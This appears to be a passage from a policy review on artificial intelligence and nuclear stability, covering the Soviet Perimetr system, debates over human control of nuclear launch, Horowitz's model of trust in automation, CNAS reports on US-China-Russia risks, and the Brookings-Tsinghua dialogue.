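Accounts disagree about whether Perimetr ever entered service. Several former officials say it did, although it is unclear how much of it was automatic. Others say the Soviet Union investigated a dead-hand system, and possibly built one, but never deployed it. They may have been referring only to a fully automatic version, in which case the claims don't conflict. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, cite senior Russian officials who called Perimetr "combat ready" in 2011 and "improved" in 2018. Those officials had an interest in making Russian retaliation sound certain. Public accounts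 don't establish what role, if any, AI plays in the system.

Moscow didn't tell Washington about Perimetr, so the system couldn't deter an American attack. The former officers explain that it was meant to influence Soviet leaders, who could wait after an ambiguous warning because they would know that retaliation was assured. Perimetr may therefore have made a hasty launch less likely, while making a sensor error much more dangerous once someone had switched it on. The restraint the officers describe doesn't require the attacker to know about the system, unlike the deterrence that Geist and Lohn attribute to automatic retaliation.

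A state could also announce automatic retaliation as a way of tying its own hands. The trouble is that software is invisible. Horowitz and colleagues compare this to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window for the other driver to see. (Horowitz and Joshua Schwartz have since studied such threats with survey experiments.)

### Scharre and Depp on human control

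By 2024, the United States had promised to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Depp and Scharre, both then at CNAS, welcomed the promise but argued that the Pentagon still had to decide what it meant in practice. For example, if an officer hands the president an attack recommendation that an algorithm produced, it isn't clear that any human has judged it. They also asked how much raw data people should have to look at, and whether a person who only watches for malfunctions counts as being in the loop.

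Depp and Scharre doubt that a person passively monitoring an automated system is much of a safeguard. They argue that it is unrealistic to expect someone to watch a machine perform for hours, then suddenly notice a failure and take over correctly. The United States already uses two independent kinds of sensor, usually satellites and ground radar, to confirm an attack for early warning. Depp and Scharre ask whether it should also use two independent AI systems, much as SIPRI recommended.

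Horowitz and Scharre want the United States to make two unambiguous commitments. The first is never to build a dead-hand system. Current policy already seems to rule one out, but they want an explicit statement because some American analysts have called for such a system. The second is not to put nuclear weapons on unmanned vehicles that can return from a patrol. In 2016, General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said he preferred a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, especially for nuclear missions, but his preference isn't official policy.

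Horowitz and Scharre also see advantages in a law requiring human control, because a future administration can drop a policy on its own but needs Congress to change a law. In the 1980s, Congress required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for strategic missile defences, and a bill introduced in April 2023 would deny funding to any system that launches nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. The case for a law has become stronger since the Trump administration left it unclear whether the 2022 promise of human control still holds.

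In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Scharre and Depp maintained their view from two years earlier that promises of human control are useful but incomplete. They considered China's November 2024 statement a valuable first step of the kind they had called for, though Russia has not joined it. They described progress among the nuclear powers as modest.

Horowitz and Scharre's description of the Pentagon changed more. In 2024, they worried that automation might gradually enter nuclear operations before anyone had written the rules. In 2026, they reported that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. The military had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in recent operations in Iran. Work on nuclear command systems had also continued, including work to protect them from cyberattack.

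This is only partly reassuring. Intelligence analysis is one of the activities Depp and Scharre asked about in 2024, because it can inform a decision on nuclear use. If an analyst's software misreads an adversary's missile movements, the error can affect that decision whether or not the software belongs to the nuclear command system.

### Horowitz's model of reliability and belief

Most writing on this subject is pessimistic. For *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin used a chatbot to search for publications since 2022 and got several hundred hits. Excluding publications by the American military and those on arms control, he found that views of AI in nuclear weapon systems were predominantly negative. A chatbot search is a rough measure, but its results fit the literature covered so far.

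In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) thinks the pessimists and their critics could both be right, at different times, because a technology's reliability and people's beliefs about it change at different speeds. At first, people expect more from the technology than it can deliver, and if a military deploys it at this stage, its operators trust it too much. Accidents and disappointments then lower people's opinion of the technology while engineers go on improving it, so users trust it too little. With enough experience, people's beliefs match the technology's actual reliability, which Horowitz calls calibration.

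| Period | Belief compared with reliability | Likely mistake | Example in early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Too high | Using a system that isn't ready | An officer accepts a false alarm |
| Trust gap | Too low | Leaving a good system unused | Software could expose a false alarm, but nobody consults it |
| Calibration | About right | Fewest mistakes of either kind | Operators know when to doubt the system |

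Invented numbers can illustrate Horowitz's argument, which he makes without equations. Suppose a military will deploy warning software only if it believes the software is right at least 99 per cent of the time. Early on, the software is right 95 per cent of the time, but commanders believe the figure is 99.5 per cent. They deploy it, expecting one error in 200 cases and getting one in 20. Some years later, the real figure is 99.5 per cent, but after a few accidents commanders believe it is 95 per cent, so they do not use the software.

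The reliability a state requires before deploying software matters as much as the gap between perceived and actual reliability. A state that fears for its second strike might accept 90 per cent reliability, and would then deploy the early software even if it knew exactly how unreliable it was. Accurate estimates of reliability would prevent a secure state's mistakes but would not stop an insecure state from taking a risk it understood. Horowitz's model connects with the 2019 argument on this point, and he still regards confidence in second-strike forces as fundamental.

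He adds that autocrats may also accept lower standards because they often distrust their own soldiers, who might refuse an order to launch, and an algorithm leaves fewer people between the leader and the weapon. This makes the argument about insecurity harder to test, because Russia and North Korea are autocracies that also feel militarily inferior to the United States, and either explanation fits them. Horowitz names Pakistan as another vulnerable state that might be tempted by automation, but Pakistan has endorsed human control through the non-binding Blueprint for Action. Horowitz calls the matter an empirical question that the coming years should help answer.

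In the model, technical progress is most dangerous at a moderate pace, when software is good enough to generate enthusiasm but still has serious faults. Very fast progress would fix those faults sooner, and very slow progress would discourage militaries from deploying the software at all. For surveillance, however, slower progress is safer, because good tracking software threatens other states' missiles even if its users trust it the right amount.

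### One case of overtrust and one of undertrust

Horowitz's main military example of overtrust is the Patriot air defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had misidentified, even though a human had the final say on whether to fire in both cases. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" throughout the Patriot force. The Army later began training operators on similar scenarios so that they would question the system.

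SIPRI's study blames a lack of time instead, and Depp and Scharre describe a mix of human and technical failures. These explanations are compatible, since an operator with only seconds to decide has little choice but to trust the display. But they call for different remedies, because training operators to question the display won't help much if they have no time to do so.

The case also fits the model imperfectly. Patriot had already been used in the 1991 Gulf War, so its crews were not dealing with a new and overhyped technology, yet twelve years of experience had not taught them how far to trust it.

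Horowitz's example of undertrust comes from the American Civil War. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature technologies when the war began, but leading Union generals didn't trust them and preferred the muzzle-loaders their soldiers knew. Horowitz cites research suggesting that the delay in adopting the new rifles probably hurt the Union Army's performance.

That is a fair example of a trust gap, though his account gives no sign that the generals had first been too enthusiastic about the new rifles. It supports the claim that militaries can be too cautious, but not the sequence of stages. Horowitz acknowledges that some technologies skip the hype, and gives DVD players as an example.

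Trusting automation too little can also be dangerous in nuclear forces. If better software could show that an alarm was false, refusing to use it would leave leaders with the same risk of error as before. Still, Horowitz thinks slightly too little trust might be useful in missile warning, because it helps guard against automation bias.

Calibration may be the hardest stage to reach. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that good performance in peacetime could lull leaders into trusting a system that had never faced a real crisis. If a warning system runs for ten years without a false alarm, a standard statistical rule supports only the conclusion that false alarms probably occur less than about once every three years. The record is not evidence that the system would recognize a real attack. Developers also keep replacing AI models, and operators who have learned the faults of one version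 may have to start again with the next.

Horowitz puts much of his hope in education. He and Lauren Kahn found that people who know a little about AI tend to be overconfident in it, and that greater knowledge and experience can reduce automation bias. Training can therefore help before a technology matures, but it can't give people experience of a nuclear crisis.

### Why AI may not destabilize

Horowitz thinks many of the alarming scenarios require governments to act against their obvious interests. Leaders usually want to keep their options open in a crisis, and a machine that launches weapons by itself takes those options away. Militaries also want their weapons to work, so they test new systems heavily, and the difficulty of validating AI is already a major obstacle to its adoption in the American armed forces. Awareness of the risks could make militaries more careful about where they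 use AI.

Horowitz's argument has some merit, but a military can want a system to work without knowing whether it does, as the US Army presumably did with Patriot. The 2019 paper also expressed less confidence in nuclear organizations, because their safety record gives some reason for doubt. The argument is better at explaining why nobody is rushing to automate a launch than at ruling out smaller mistakes in warning or intelligence.

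He also points out that the people who would do the job instead of a machine are fallible too, and make mistakes in war when they are tired, angry or badly trained. If software recognized a launch sooner, leaders would have more time for slow, deliberate thinking, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 2, instead of the quick judgements of System 1.

Horowitz largely keeps the skeptical 2019 position on finding missiles. He is more open than before to the idea that unmanned nuclear platforms could help stability. But he expects most states to reject them for fear of losing control, though he calls Russia "admittedly a large caveat".

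He worries less about fast conventional defeat than some other authors do, because nuclear war plans already assume that the conventional war has gone badly. He accepts that this argument weakens if conventional and nuclear forces share command systems. SIPRI's later work identifies that kind of entanglement as a central risk, so this exception may matter as much as his main argument.

### An autonomous incidents agreement

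To reduce the remaining risks, Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. Like the rules of behavior that SIPRI's researchers proposed, it would borrow from the 1972 Soviet-American agreement on incidents at sea. States would tell each other about the autonomous systems they deploy and share information about accidents. If a drone strayed into another country's waters, the state that owned it would have an established way to notify that country.

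An owner's claim that an incident was a malfunction is harder to believe when software is involved. Damage to a ship is visible, but outsiders can't tell whether a drone malfunctioned or followed instructions. Prior notice would help because others could check the owner's explanation against it. Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime and credits the 1972 original with only mildly reducing risk.

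States may also hesitate to share information that reveals what their systems can do or helps a rival fix its own. Horowitz therefore suggests that they start by sharing techniques that improve safety without improving performance, though he concedes it is unclear what these would be for AI.

He would add a commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. By his own theory, however, the states least sure of their second-strike capability have the most to gain from automation and are the least likely to sign. The incidents agreement looks more promising because it calls for notice and explanations, and doesn't require a vulnerable state to give up anything it thinks it needs to survive.

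### Shanahan's warning and Heritage's case for limited use

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, is more worried than Horowitz. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) judges that the risks to strategic stability are likely to outweigh the benefits if AI significantly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces human involvement in launches. He expects AI to be very valuable for other uses, such as warhead design and weapon safety. He also thinks that dismissing machines in favor of gut instinct could be just as calamitous as automation bias.

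Shanahan's larger concern is AI outside the formal nuclear command system. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them. An error in one model could pass through several others before it reached a leader. An officer might use a language model to summarize a non-nuclear problem, and the summary might end up in a nuclear assessment with no mention of where it came from. Shanahan also fears AI agents, programs that act across computer networks with little supervision, because their behavior is hard to predict.

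This exposes a gap in Horowitz's model, which assumes that users know they are relying on a machine and have some opinion of it. A president who doesn't know that AI shaped a briefing can't trust the AI too much or too little. Shanahan proposes requiring officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. That seems a sensible minimum, though a busy staff may not know every tool that contributed to a report.

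Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, argues for putting AI closer to nuclear decisions. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he agrees that machines should never decide to launch. He quotes Shanahan as saying that AI in nuclear command will be destabilizing, but Shanahan was reporting what other scholars had argued. Peters and Shanahan disagree more narrowly, about whether language models should help leaders predict an enemy's reactions.

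Peters imagines that the United States is at war with China and considering a conventional strike on a naval base on Hainan island. A model of Chinese leaders, goals and forces might estimate a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several. After a Chinese nuclear attack, they could use the same model to look for the nuclear option most likely to end the war.

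Peters argues that if AI can predict an adversary's behavior better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. That condition is hard to verify. Checking a forecast of a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use would require dozens of comparable crises, and there has never been even one American strike on a Chinese naval base. Human advisers lack this experience too, but their uncertainty is easier to recognize in a phrase like "they might go nuclear" than in a figure like "2 per cent", which sounds like a measurement.

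Shanahan considers today's language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. On present evidence, his argument is the stronger one. Peters's model might still be useful in peacetime exercises, where planners could use it to find enemy reactions they had overlooked and would have time to question its numbers. In a war, it could work like a more sophisticated VRYAN, attaching precise figures to leaders' existing fears or hopes.

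## CNAS on AI in the rivalry of the United States, China and Russia

Peters assumes a war between the United States and China and asks how AI could help fight it, while two CNAS reports cover how AI could help cause one. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), by Jacob Stokes and Alexander Sullivan with Noah Greene, describes five "pathways", or causal links, from military AI to conflict. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), by Stokes, Colin Kahl, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker, adds Russia and focuses on nuclear weapons.

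The 2023 report avoids the term "strategic stability" because it has many competing definitions, some limited to the balance of nuclear forces. It uses "strategic risks" instead, meaning increased risks of armed conflict or the threat of nuclear war between Washington and Beijing. By this definition, a conventional war over Taiwan counts as a failure even if neither side considers using a nuclear weapon. The framework can therefore include factors that SIPRI's narrow definition would mostly leave out, such as better Chinese logistics.

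### Five pathways to conflict

Stokes explained the pathways to a congressional commission a few months later in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes 2024), testimony he partly adapted from the report.

The first pathway is a shift in the overall military balance. Stokes expects many of the most practical early uses of AI to be mundane, such as maintenance, logistics and training, which would give the People's Liberation Army (PLA) more capability for each renminbi it spends. In a hypothetical air force of 200 fighters, 60 per cent might be ready to fly on any given day. If software that predicts faults raised that share to 75 per cent, the force would gain 30 usable aircraft, as many as it would get by buying 50 more at the old rate. New weapons add to such gains. China is developing the FH-97A, for example, an autonomous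 aircraft that flies in a team with a crewed one. Stokes argues that if these improvements together tip the balance towards Beijing, the risk of conflict could rise. He considers this perhaps the most likely source of strategic risk from military AI, though it is hard to measure and AI would never be the only cause.

AI can also affect leaders' decisions by leaving them less time, giving them bad information, or tempting a rival to disrupt their deliberations with large-scale information operations. Stokes expects China to use AI in cyber operations, including attacks on an opponent's AI. If Chinese hackers tampered with the software that American analysts use to count landing ships in Chinese ports, Washington might notice an invasion fleet several days late and have only hours to respond.

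Uncrewed systems could lead to all three kinds of escalation. A government might deliberately send a drone where it would not risk a pilot. The other side might find the flight more provocative than the government expected, or the drone might malfunction. For example, Beijing might send a swarm of drones towards an American destroyer as a warning, and the captain might open fire, unable to tell whether they carried explosives.

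AI is useful in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance because it can find patterns in huge amounts of data. It could also make new kinds of surveillance possible where norms are weak or absent, and Stokes gives some surveillance balloons as an example. In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and the American secretary of state postponed a visit to Beijing. The incident shows that surveillance can damage relations, but it is weak evidence about AI because the balloon would have caused a dispute with or without it.

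The fifth pathway is command, control and communications. The PLA's concept of "multidomain precision warfare" treats the networks that connect American forces as a weakness. The PLA would attack a satellite link or supply system that many ships depend on, rather than fight ship against ship. Finding such targets during a battle requires processing information faster than people can, so the concept depends heavily on AI. The United States is pursuing a similar concept, Joint All-Domain Command and Control. If both sides can coordinate their own forces quickly and cut the other's links, each has a reason to fire before it loses contact with its weapons.

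In his testimony, Stokes adds nuclear weapons as a separate risk. He thinks AI could help track mobile missiles and even submarines, especially when combined with quantum sensors. In 2024 he called these uses "still only theoretical" but possibly feasible in the medium term, so he is less skeptical than Horowitz and colleagues.

Public evidence of China's progress is limited. Stokes cites a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, which examined 343 PLA equipment contracts and found seven areas of investment in AI, from autonomous vehicles to target recognition. But he found few public reports of specific AI systems in service, and none of the PLA's lethal weapons seemed to have meaningful AI-based autonomy. Corruption, a shortage of skilled staff and American export controls could hold the PLA back. Its commanders may also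 distrust software they can't fully control, although Chinese leaders might trust programmable machines more than people.

CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) points to newer research on thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The requests are a good guide to what the PLA wants, but they don't prove that anyone has built it. The five pathways are therefore plausible mechanisms, and nobody has yet shown how likely any of them is to lead to war.

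### Three categories of nuclear risk

The 2025 report divides nuclear risks into three categories. The first is AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The second is AI's effect on the structure of the nuclear balance. *The AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), CNAS's summary of the report, calls this category "broader challenges to strategic stability". Software that reveals where missile submarines are would belong in it. The third is the entanglement of AI-enabled conventional systems with nuclear risks.

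Entanglement, the use of the same systems for nuclear and conventional operations, links the 2025 report to the PLA's plan to attack networks. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025), some estimates put American NC3 at more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Some of these, such as early-warning satellites, also support conventional operations.

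Chinese planners might use software to find the communications links whose loss would hurt American conventional forces most. The software would tend to select links that many users share, which are also more likely to carry nuclear warnings or orders. Unless the planners know about a link's nuclear role and enter it into the software, the selection would not take that role into account. Washington could then misread a conventional attack as preparation for a nuclear one, the misreading that Acton describes.

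An attacker may spare targets that could be nuclear, as Kroenig and Massa suggest, but only if it knows which ones they are. The United States could tell China which links to avoid, but China would then also know which ones to attack if it wanted to disable the US nuclear force. China might also suspect the United States of using the list to protect conventional communications.

Johnson, in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI-enhanced conventional weapons will increase the risk of inadvertent escalation where nuclear and non-nuclear weapons are mixed, and that faster warfare will make this worse. But the argument does not depend on AI, because human planners could also target a link shared by both kinds of weapons without knowing its nuclear role. AI mainly adds more such choices in less time, with fewer people checking each one.

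CNAS recommends investing in AI-enabled cyber and space capabilities that make American systems easier to defend and harder to disable. If software can quickly reroute messages when a satellite is lost, an enemy gains less by attacking one. This is one of the better arguments that AI can be stabilizing, provided the investment goes into protecting American satellites rather than attacking Chinese ones.

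### Applying the three factors to early warning

According to CNAS, the risk in a particular case depends on the role of humans, the degree to which an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and the balance between offence and defence. Depending on these factors, the same basic software for AI-assisted early warning can be stabilizing or dangerous.

The human role depends on more than whether a person makes the final decision. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) reports that presenters at a workshop worried less about AI outputs that people could check without time pressure than about outputs that nobody could check and that were meant to support a rapid decision. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, found from expert interviews that a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient. Depp and Scharre's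 question about how much raw data that person should see is also relevant.

A calculation, which is not from CNAS, shows why single points of failure matter. Suppose satellites and ground radars each produce a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and their errors are independent. Both will be wrong on the same day about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years. Now suppose a single AI model interprets both sets of data, and on one day in 10,000 a fault makes it report an attack in both. A false alarm that appears to come from two sources will then occur about once every 27 years. The model may be more accurate than either of the old systems, but using it to interpret both sets of data removes much of the benefit of having two.

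The balance between offence and defence can refer here to whether it is easier to fool or hack the warning software than to protect it. It can also refer to the wider military balance, since better warning helps a state launch its missiles before an attack destroys them. Early warning could strengthen a state's position in the wider balance even if the software is easier to attack than to protect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* lists information security among the serious concerns about using AI in early warning. It assigns less operational risk to using AI to model how warheads age, where nobody has to act on the answer within minutes.

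| Factor | Safer warning system | More dangerous warning system |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Officers can see the original data and have time to check it | Leaders receive only a conclusion and must act at once |
| Single point of failure | Satellites and radars use separate models | One model interprets all the data |
| Offence and defence | Operators can usually detect attempts to fool the system | A rival can cheaply fake or hide an attack |

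The safer system would probably be stabilizing because it would give leaders better information and several chances to catch an error. The more dangerous system could cause an accidental nuclear war even if it performed better in ordinary tests.

Most real systems would fall somewhere in between, and the factors come with no method for weighing one against another. They also affect each other. A second model reduces the risk of a single failure but gives hackers another target. If every screen in the room depends on the same model, adding officers doesn't help much, because they all see the same mistake. For early warning, independent sources of information therefore seem to matter more than the number of people involved.

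### Why three nuclear powers are harder to stabilize than two

CNAS argues that China's growing arsenal has replaced a nuclear order led by the United States and Russia with "a more volatile tripolar one". In its own summary, CNAS writes more cautiously that the old order "has started to give way". The cautious wording seems better, since China still has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States or Russia.

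Two rivals can both be satisfied with equal arsenals, but three states can't all feel safe by matching each other's numbers, because a state may worry about fighting both of the others at once and want as many warheads as they have together. Let the three arsenals be a, b and c. If the first two states both want this, a must be at least b + c, and b must be at least a + c. Adding these conditions gives a + b ≥ a + b + 2c, which is impossible unless c is zero, so even two of the three states can't both have what they want while the third has any warheads.

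The same problem appears in force planning. *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* says that the easiest way to enlarge American forces would be to load one to two thousand reserve warheads onto existing delivery systems once New START expired in 2026. It warns that China and Russia would both then feel pressure to respond. Even if the American increase were aimed at China, a Russian response could make the United States feel that it needed still more warheads.

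States don't have to think this way, because a country whose submarines could survive an attack by both rivals and still retaliate doesn't need as many warheads as the two have together. AI could make the three-way problem worse. If a government fears that AI will expose its submarines or mobile missiles, it may buy more of them as insurance, and both rivals will notice.

The Center for Global Security Research (2026), part of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached a similar conclusion at a workshop. Its summary says that there is no equilibrium that all three powers would judge stable. Their goals, strategies and geography differ, and their relationships are linked to other rivalries across Europe and Asia. *Strategic stability in a new era* adds that nobody outside China can be sure why it is building up its forces, which makes it hard to know what would persuade it to stop.

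Diplomacy is also harder among three rivals. An agreement between the United States and Russia leaves China free to keep building, so either of them may refuse to sign without China. CNAS notes that American relations with Russia and China have become more strained, while those two countries have been coordinating more. AI could also make blame harder to assign. If someone corrupted an American warning system, the United States would have two capable suspects rather than the one obvious suspect of a two-sided rivalry, and it might accuse the wrong country or suspect that both had acted together.

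The argument that three powers are less stable than two is fairly convincing, but most of it would hold without AI. AI matters mainly because it adds to each government's doubts about whether its forces would survive and what its rivals can do.

### What CNAS recommends

The 2023 report's nine recommendations combine competition with restraint. It wants the United States to constrain China's progress in AI for military and repressive purposes, though narrowly enough to avoid hurting itself, and to keep American military AI at the cutting edge. It also wants better intelligence on Chinese military AI. The other six recommendations are:

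- develop and follow norms for responsible military AI
- work with allies and international institutions
- negotiate measures with China to reduce the risks of military AI
- keep pursuing general crisis-management arrangements with China
- make military AI a central part of nuclear diplomacy with China
- reduce other strategic risks that the speed and unpredictability of AI could make worse

Stokes advises modest expectations for talks with China. In his testimony, he suggests starting with a ranking of military AI uses by risk, an exchange of selected information about testing, and the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed a version of that principle nine months later, so this last suggestion was at least realistic.

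The 2025 report makes eight recommendations. Besides the investment in cyber and space systems, it calls for officials to learn more about AI and nuclear weapons, bring AI into nuclear diplomacy, promote norms for its safe use and include it in reviews of the American arsenal. It also recommends close consultation with allies, because AI could change how far they trust American promises to defend them, and a wide range of crisis-management arrangements with China and Russia. It doesn't recommend slowing China's progress in AI or keeping an American lead.

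Perhaps the most useful recommendation is to develop technical and policy criteria for how and when to keep humans in the loop on all nuclear-related processes. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to add AI to NC3. The three factors could be a starting point, but someone would still have to decide how much time an officer needs or how independent two models must be.

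### Does the first pathway measure stability or advantage?

The 2023 report counts a Chinese military advantage as a risk and recommends that the United States seek an advantage of its own. Its assessment of risk therefore seems to measure relative advantage.

CNAS's reasoning depends on deterrence. A military balance in Beijing's favor makes war more likely if Beijing wants to change the status quo, particularly over Taiwan, and holds back partly because it expects to lose a war. An American edge would not have the same effect if Washington only wanted to preserve the status quo. Stokes writes that Washington should balance the needs of deterring China today with those of deterring it in five to 15 years. Flournoy (2023), a co-founder of CNAS and a former senior Pentagon official, argues more explicitly that the security of allies and a rules-based international order depend on American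 military superiority, which Washington could lose by adopting AI too slowly.

This argument is coherent, but it depends on a judgement about each country's intentions, which is separate from the effects of AI. An analyst in Beijing who thinks the United States is the more aggressive power could use the same pathway to argue that an American advantage is dangerous. CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* finds that Chinese experts cite their country's gap with the United States as a reason to develop military AI faster.

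An American lead can also cause instability even if American intentions are entirely defensive. Stokes reports that Chinese experts fear American AI could expose China's nuclear forces, and he accepts that this fear may be one reason China is expanding its arsenal. His account implies that an American advantage in tracking missiles could make a nuclear arms race worse, but he recommends keeping American military AI at the cutting edge without making an exception for missile tracking.

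The other four pathways are less open to this objection. A drone that malfunctions or a command network that invites attack is dangerous whoever owns it. The 2023 report concentrates on the Chinese side partly because it was written for American and allied readers, and by its own account it does not analyse the American approach in depth. The three factors in the 2025 report are even less one-sided, since a single point of failure is as dangerous in an American warning system as in a Russian or Chinese one.

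CNAS's other publications show the same mix of aims. *AI and International Stability* (2021) sorts risks by the features of AI and its military missions, and does not assess who gains. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, summarizes an earlier CNAS report that described the pursuit of military advantage through AI as itself a risk to strategic stability. CNAS (2025), by contrast, presents leadership in shaping how militaries use AI as an advantage that Washington can use to pressure Beijing.

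The first pathway would be a better test of stability if CNAS said which American gains would also count as risks. Better aircraft maintenance might strengthen deterrence without threatening China's ability to retaliate. Software that found Chinese missile launchers would directly threaten that ability, so it should count as a risk even though it would give the United States an advantage.

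## Brookings and the US-China dialogue on human control

Colin Kahl, a co-author of CNAS's 2025 report, also discusses these risks with Chinese experts. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run an unofficial, or Track II, dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Experts from both countries meet but don't negotiate for their governments.

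The two teams meet in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* that the teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026.

According to Brookings (2025), participants realized early on that they had no shared definitions of basic AI terms, so neither side could be sure what the other meant. Each team therefore wrote its own glossary. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) first appeared in August 2024, and the teams added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. Progress has been slow, but definitions affect what a rule covers. In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a "weapon"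 is a device for attack or defence, while "weapons and equipment" also includes related technical equipment. Software that only recommends targets probably fits the second term better, so a rule about "weapons" might not apply to it.

### Deciding what to restrict first

The dialogue's most detailed publication on military AI is *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, by Melanie Sisson of the American team, with responses from Kahl and two Chinese participants, Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian. Sisson divides an AI-related military crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. For example, a patrol drone's software might mistake a coastguard ship for a warship (initiation) and jam its radar (action). The ship then hits a fishing boat (effect), and the coastguard shoots down the next drone it sees (response). If AI also guides the response, it could fail again at that stage.

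Governments can't restrict every use at once, so Sisson offers three ways to rank them. They could multiply the probability of each kind of crisis by its seriousness, count the scenarios in which a technology could cause a crisis, or start with the technologies closest to deployment. She admits that there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities.

This is a serious problem for the first method, as some invented numbers show. Suppose drone collisions have a 1 in 10 chance of happening each year and would kill ten people, while a nuclear warning failure has a 1 in 100,000 chance and would kill 100 million. The expected deaths are one a year from collisions and 1,000 from the warning failure. But if the chance of the warning failure is 1 in a billion, its expected deaths fall to 0.1 a year and collisions become the priority. Nobody has enough evidence to tell whether the chance of such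 a failure is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion.

Sun would deal first with technologies close to deployment while watching for others that might arrive suddenly. That seems the most workable choice, since governments at least know what they are about to deploy. Sisson's framework is a method for two governments to agree on priorities, focused mainly on harm to civilians. It doesn't label any use of AI as stabilizing or destabilizing.

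### The uses each side singles out

Kahl singles out attacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and wants the United States and China to promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's. He would also require a human to authorize any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, such as when a fighter intercepts a patrol aircraft. His other proposals include notice of exercises with drone swarms and a promise not to fake official messages with AI.

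The NC3 promise addresses a danger that CNAS and SIPRI both emphasize, but it covers only interference that uses AI. A hacker who disabled a Chinese command link without AI would not break the promise, though the effect on Beijing would be the same. A promise not to interfere by any means would be more useful, but harder to make for militaries that plan to attack networks serving both nuclear and conventional forces. Kahl accepts that compliance would be hard to verify, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a drone or satellite uses AI.

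Sun thinks nuclear command and the identification of targets for lethal attacks in particular need a human "in the loop", who must approve each action, or "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. Some surveillance and logistics systems could eventually run with no human in the loop, because they don't directly cause deaths.

Both parts of this proposal have weaknesses. With a human only "on the loop", a nuclear command system could act unless somebody stopped it in time, which is weaker protection than requiring approval. A president may rely on surveillance to judge whether an attack is under way, even if surveillance doesn't kill anyone directly. Sun recognizes part of the problem and warns that human oversight is often a formality with little real chance to intervene.

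He also thinks it is often technically impossible to separate nuclear from conventional delivery systems. Instead, he wants better ways to judge in real time whether a system is being activated for a nuclear purpose, including by combining data from different sources. That would probably require more AI, and the AI would have to infer intentions, which SIPRI's researchers consider one of the technology's weak points.

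Xiao says less about particular weapons. She argues that the two countries are caught in a security dilemma and must first rebuild some trust, starting with less sensitive subjects such as safety principles. She and Sun both call for "red lines", but Sun means military uses of AI that everyone should give up, while Xiao means sensitive areas where the two countries can't cooperate. If nuclear forces are one of those areas, the dialogue will have trouble addressing the uses that Sun and Kahl worry about most.

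### Three crises in which people held back

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* defends human control with three Cold War cases. In each, a person showed more restraint than the doctrine of the time recommended, and the article argues that a machine trained on that doctrine might have started a nuclear war.

The first is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Almost all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended conventional air strikes on the Soviet missile sites. Soviet troops in Cuba, or submarine commanders with nuclear torpedoes, might have responded to such strikes with nuclear weapons. Kennedy instead imposed a naval quarantine and negotiated in private, offering to remove American missiles from Turkey and never to invade Cuba.

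The second is the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, when sensors mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for the launch of five missiles. The supposed missiles seemed perhaps 20 minutes from detonating, but Stanislav Petrov doubted that the United States would attack with so few.

The third is Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983. NATO forces loaded dummy warheads onto aircraft, and Soviet intelligence couldn't tell they were fake. Moscow then readied nuclear forces with real warheads. American intelligence noticed, but Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, realized what was happening and advised against loading real warheads in response.

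### Would a machine have launched?

The answer depends on the machine's job. Of the three men, only Kennedy could order an attack. Petrov and Perroots advised their superiors, so a machine doing either man's job could have given dangerous advice without being able to start a war itself.

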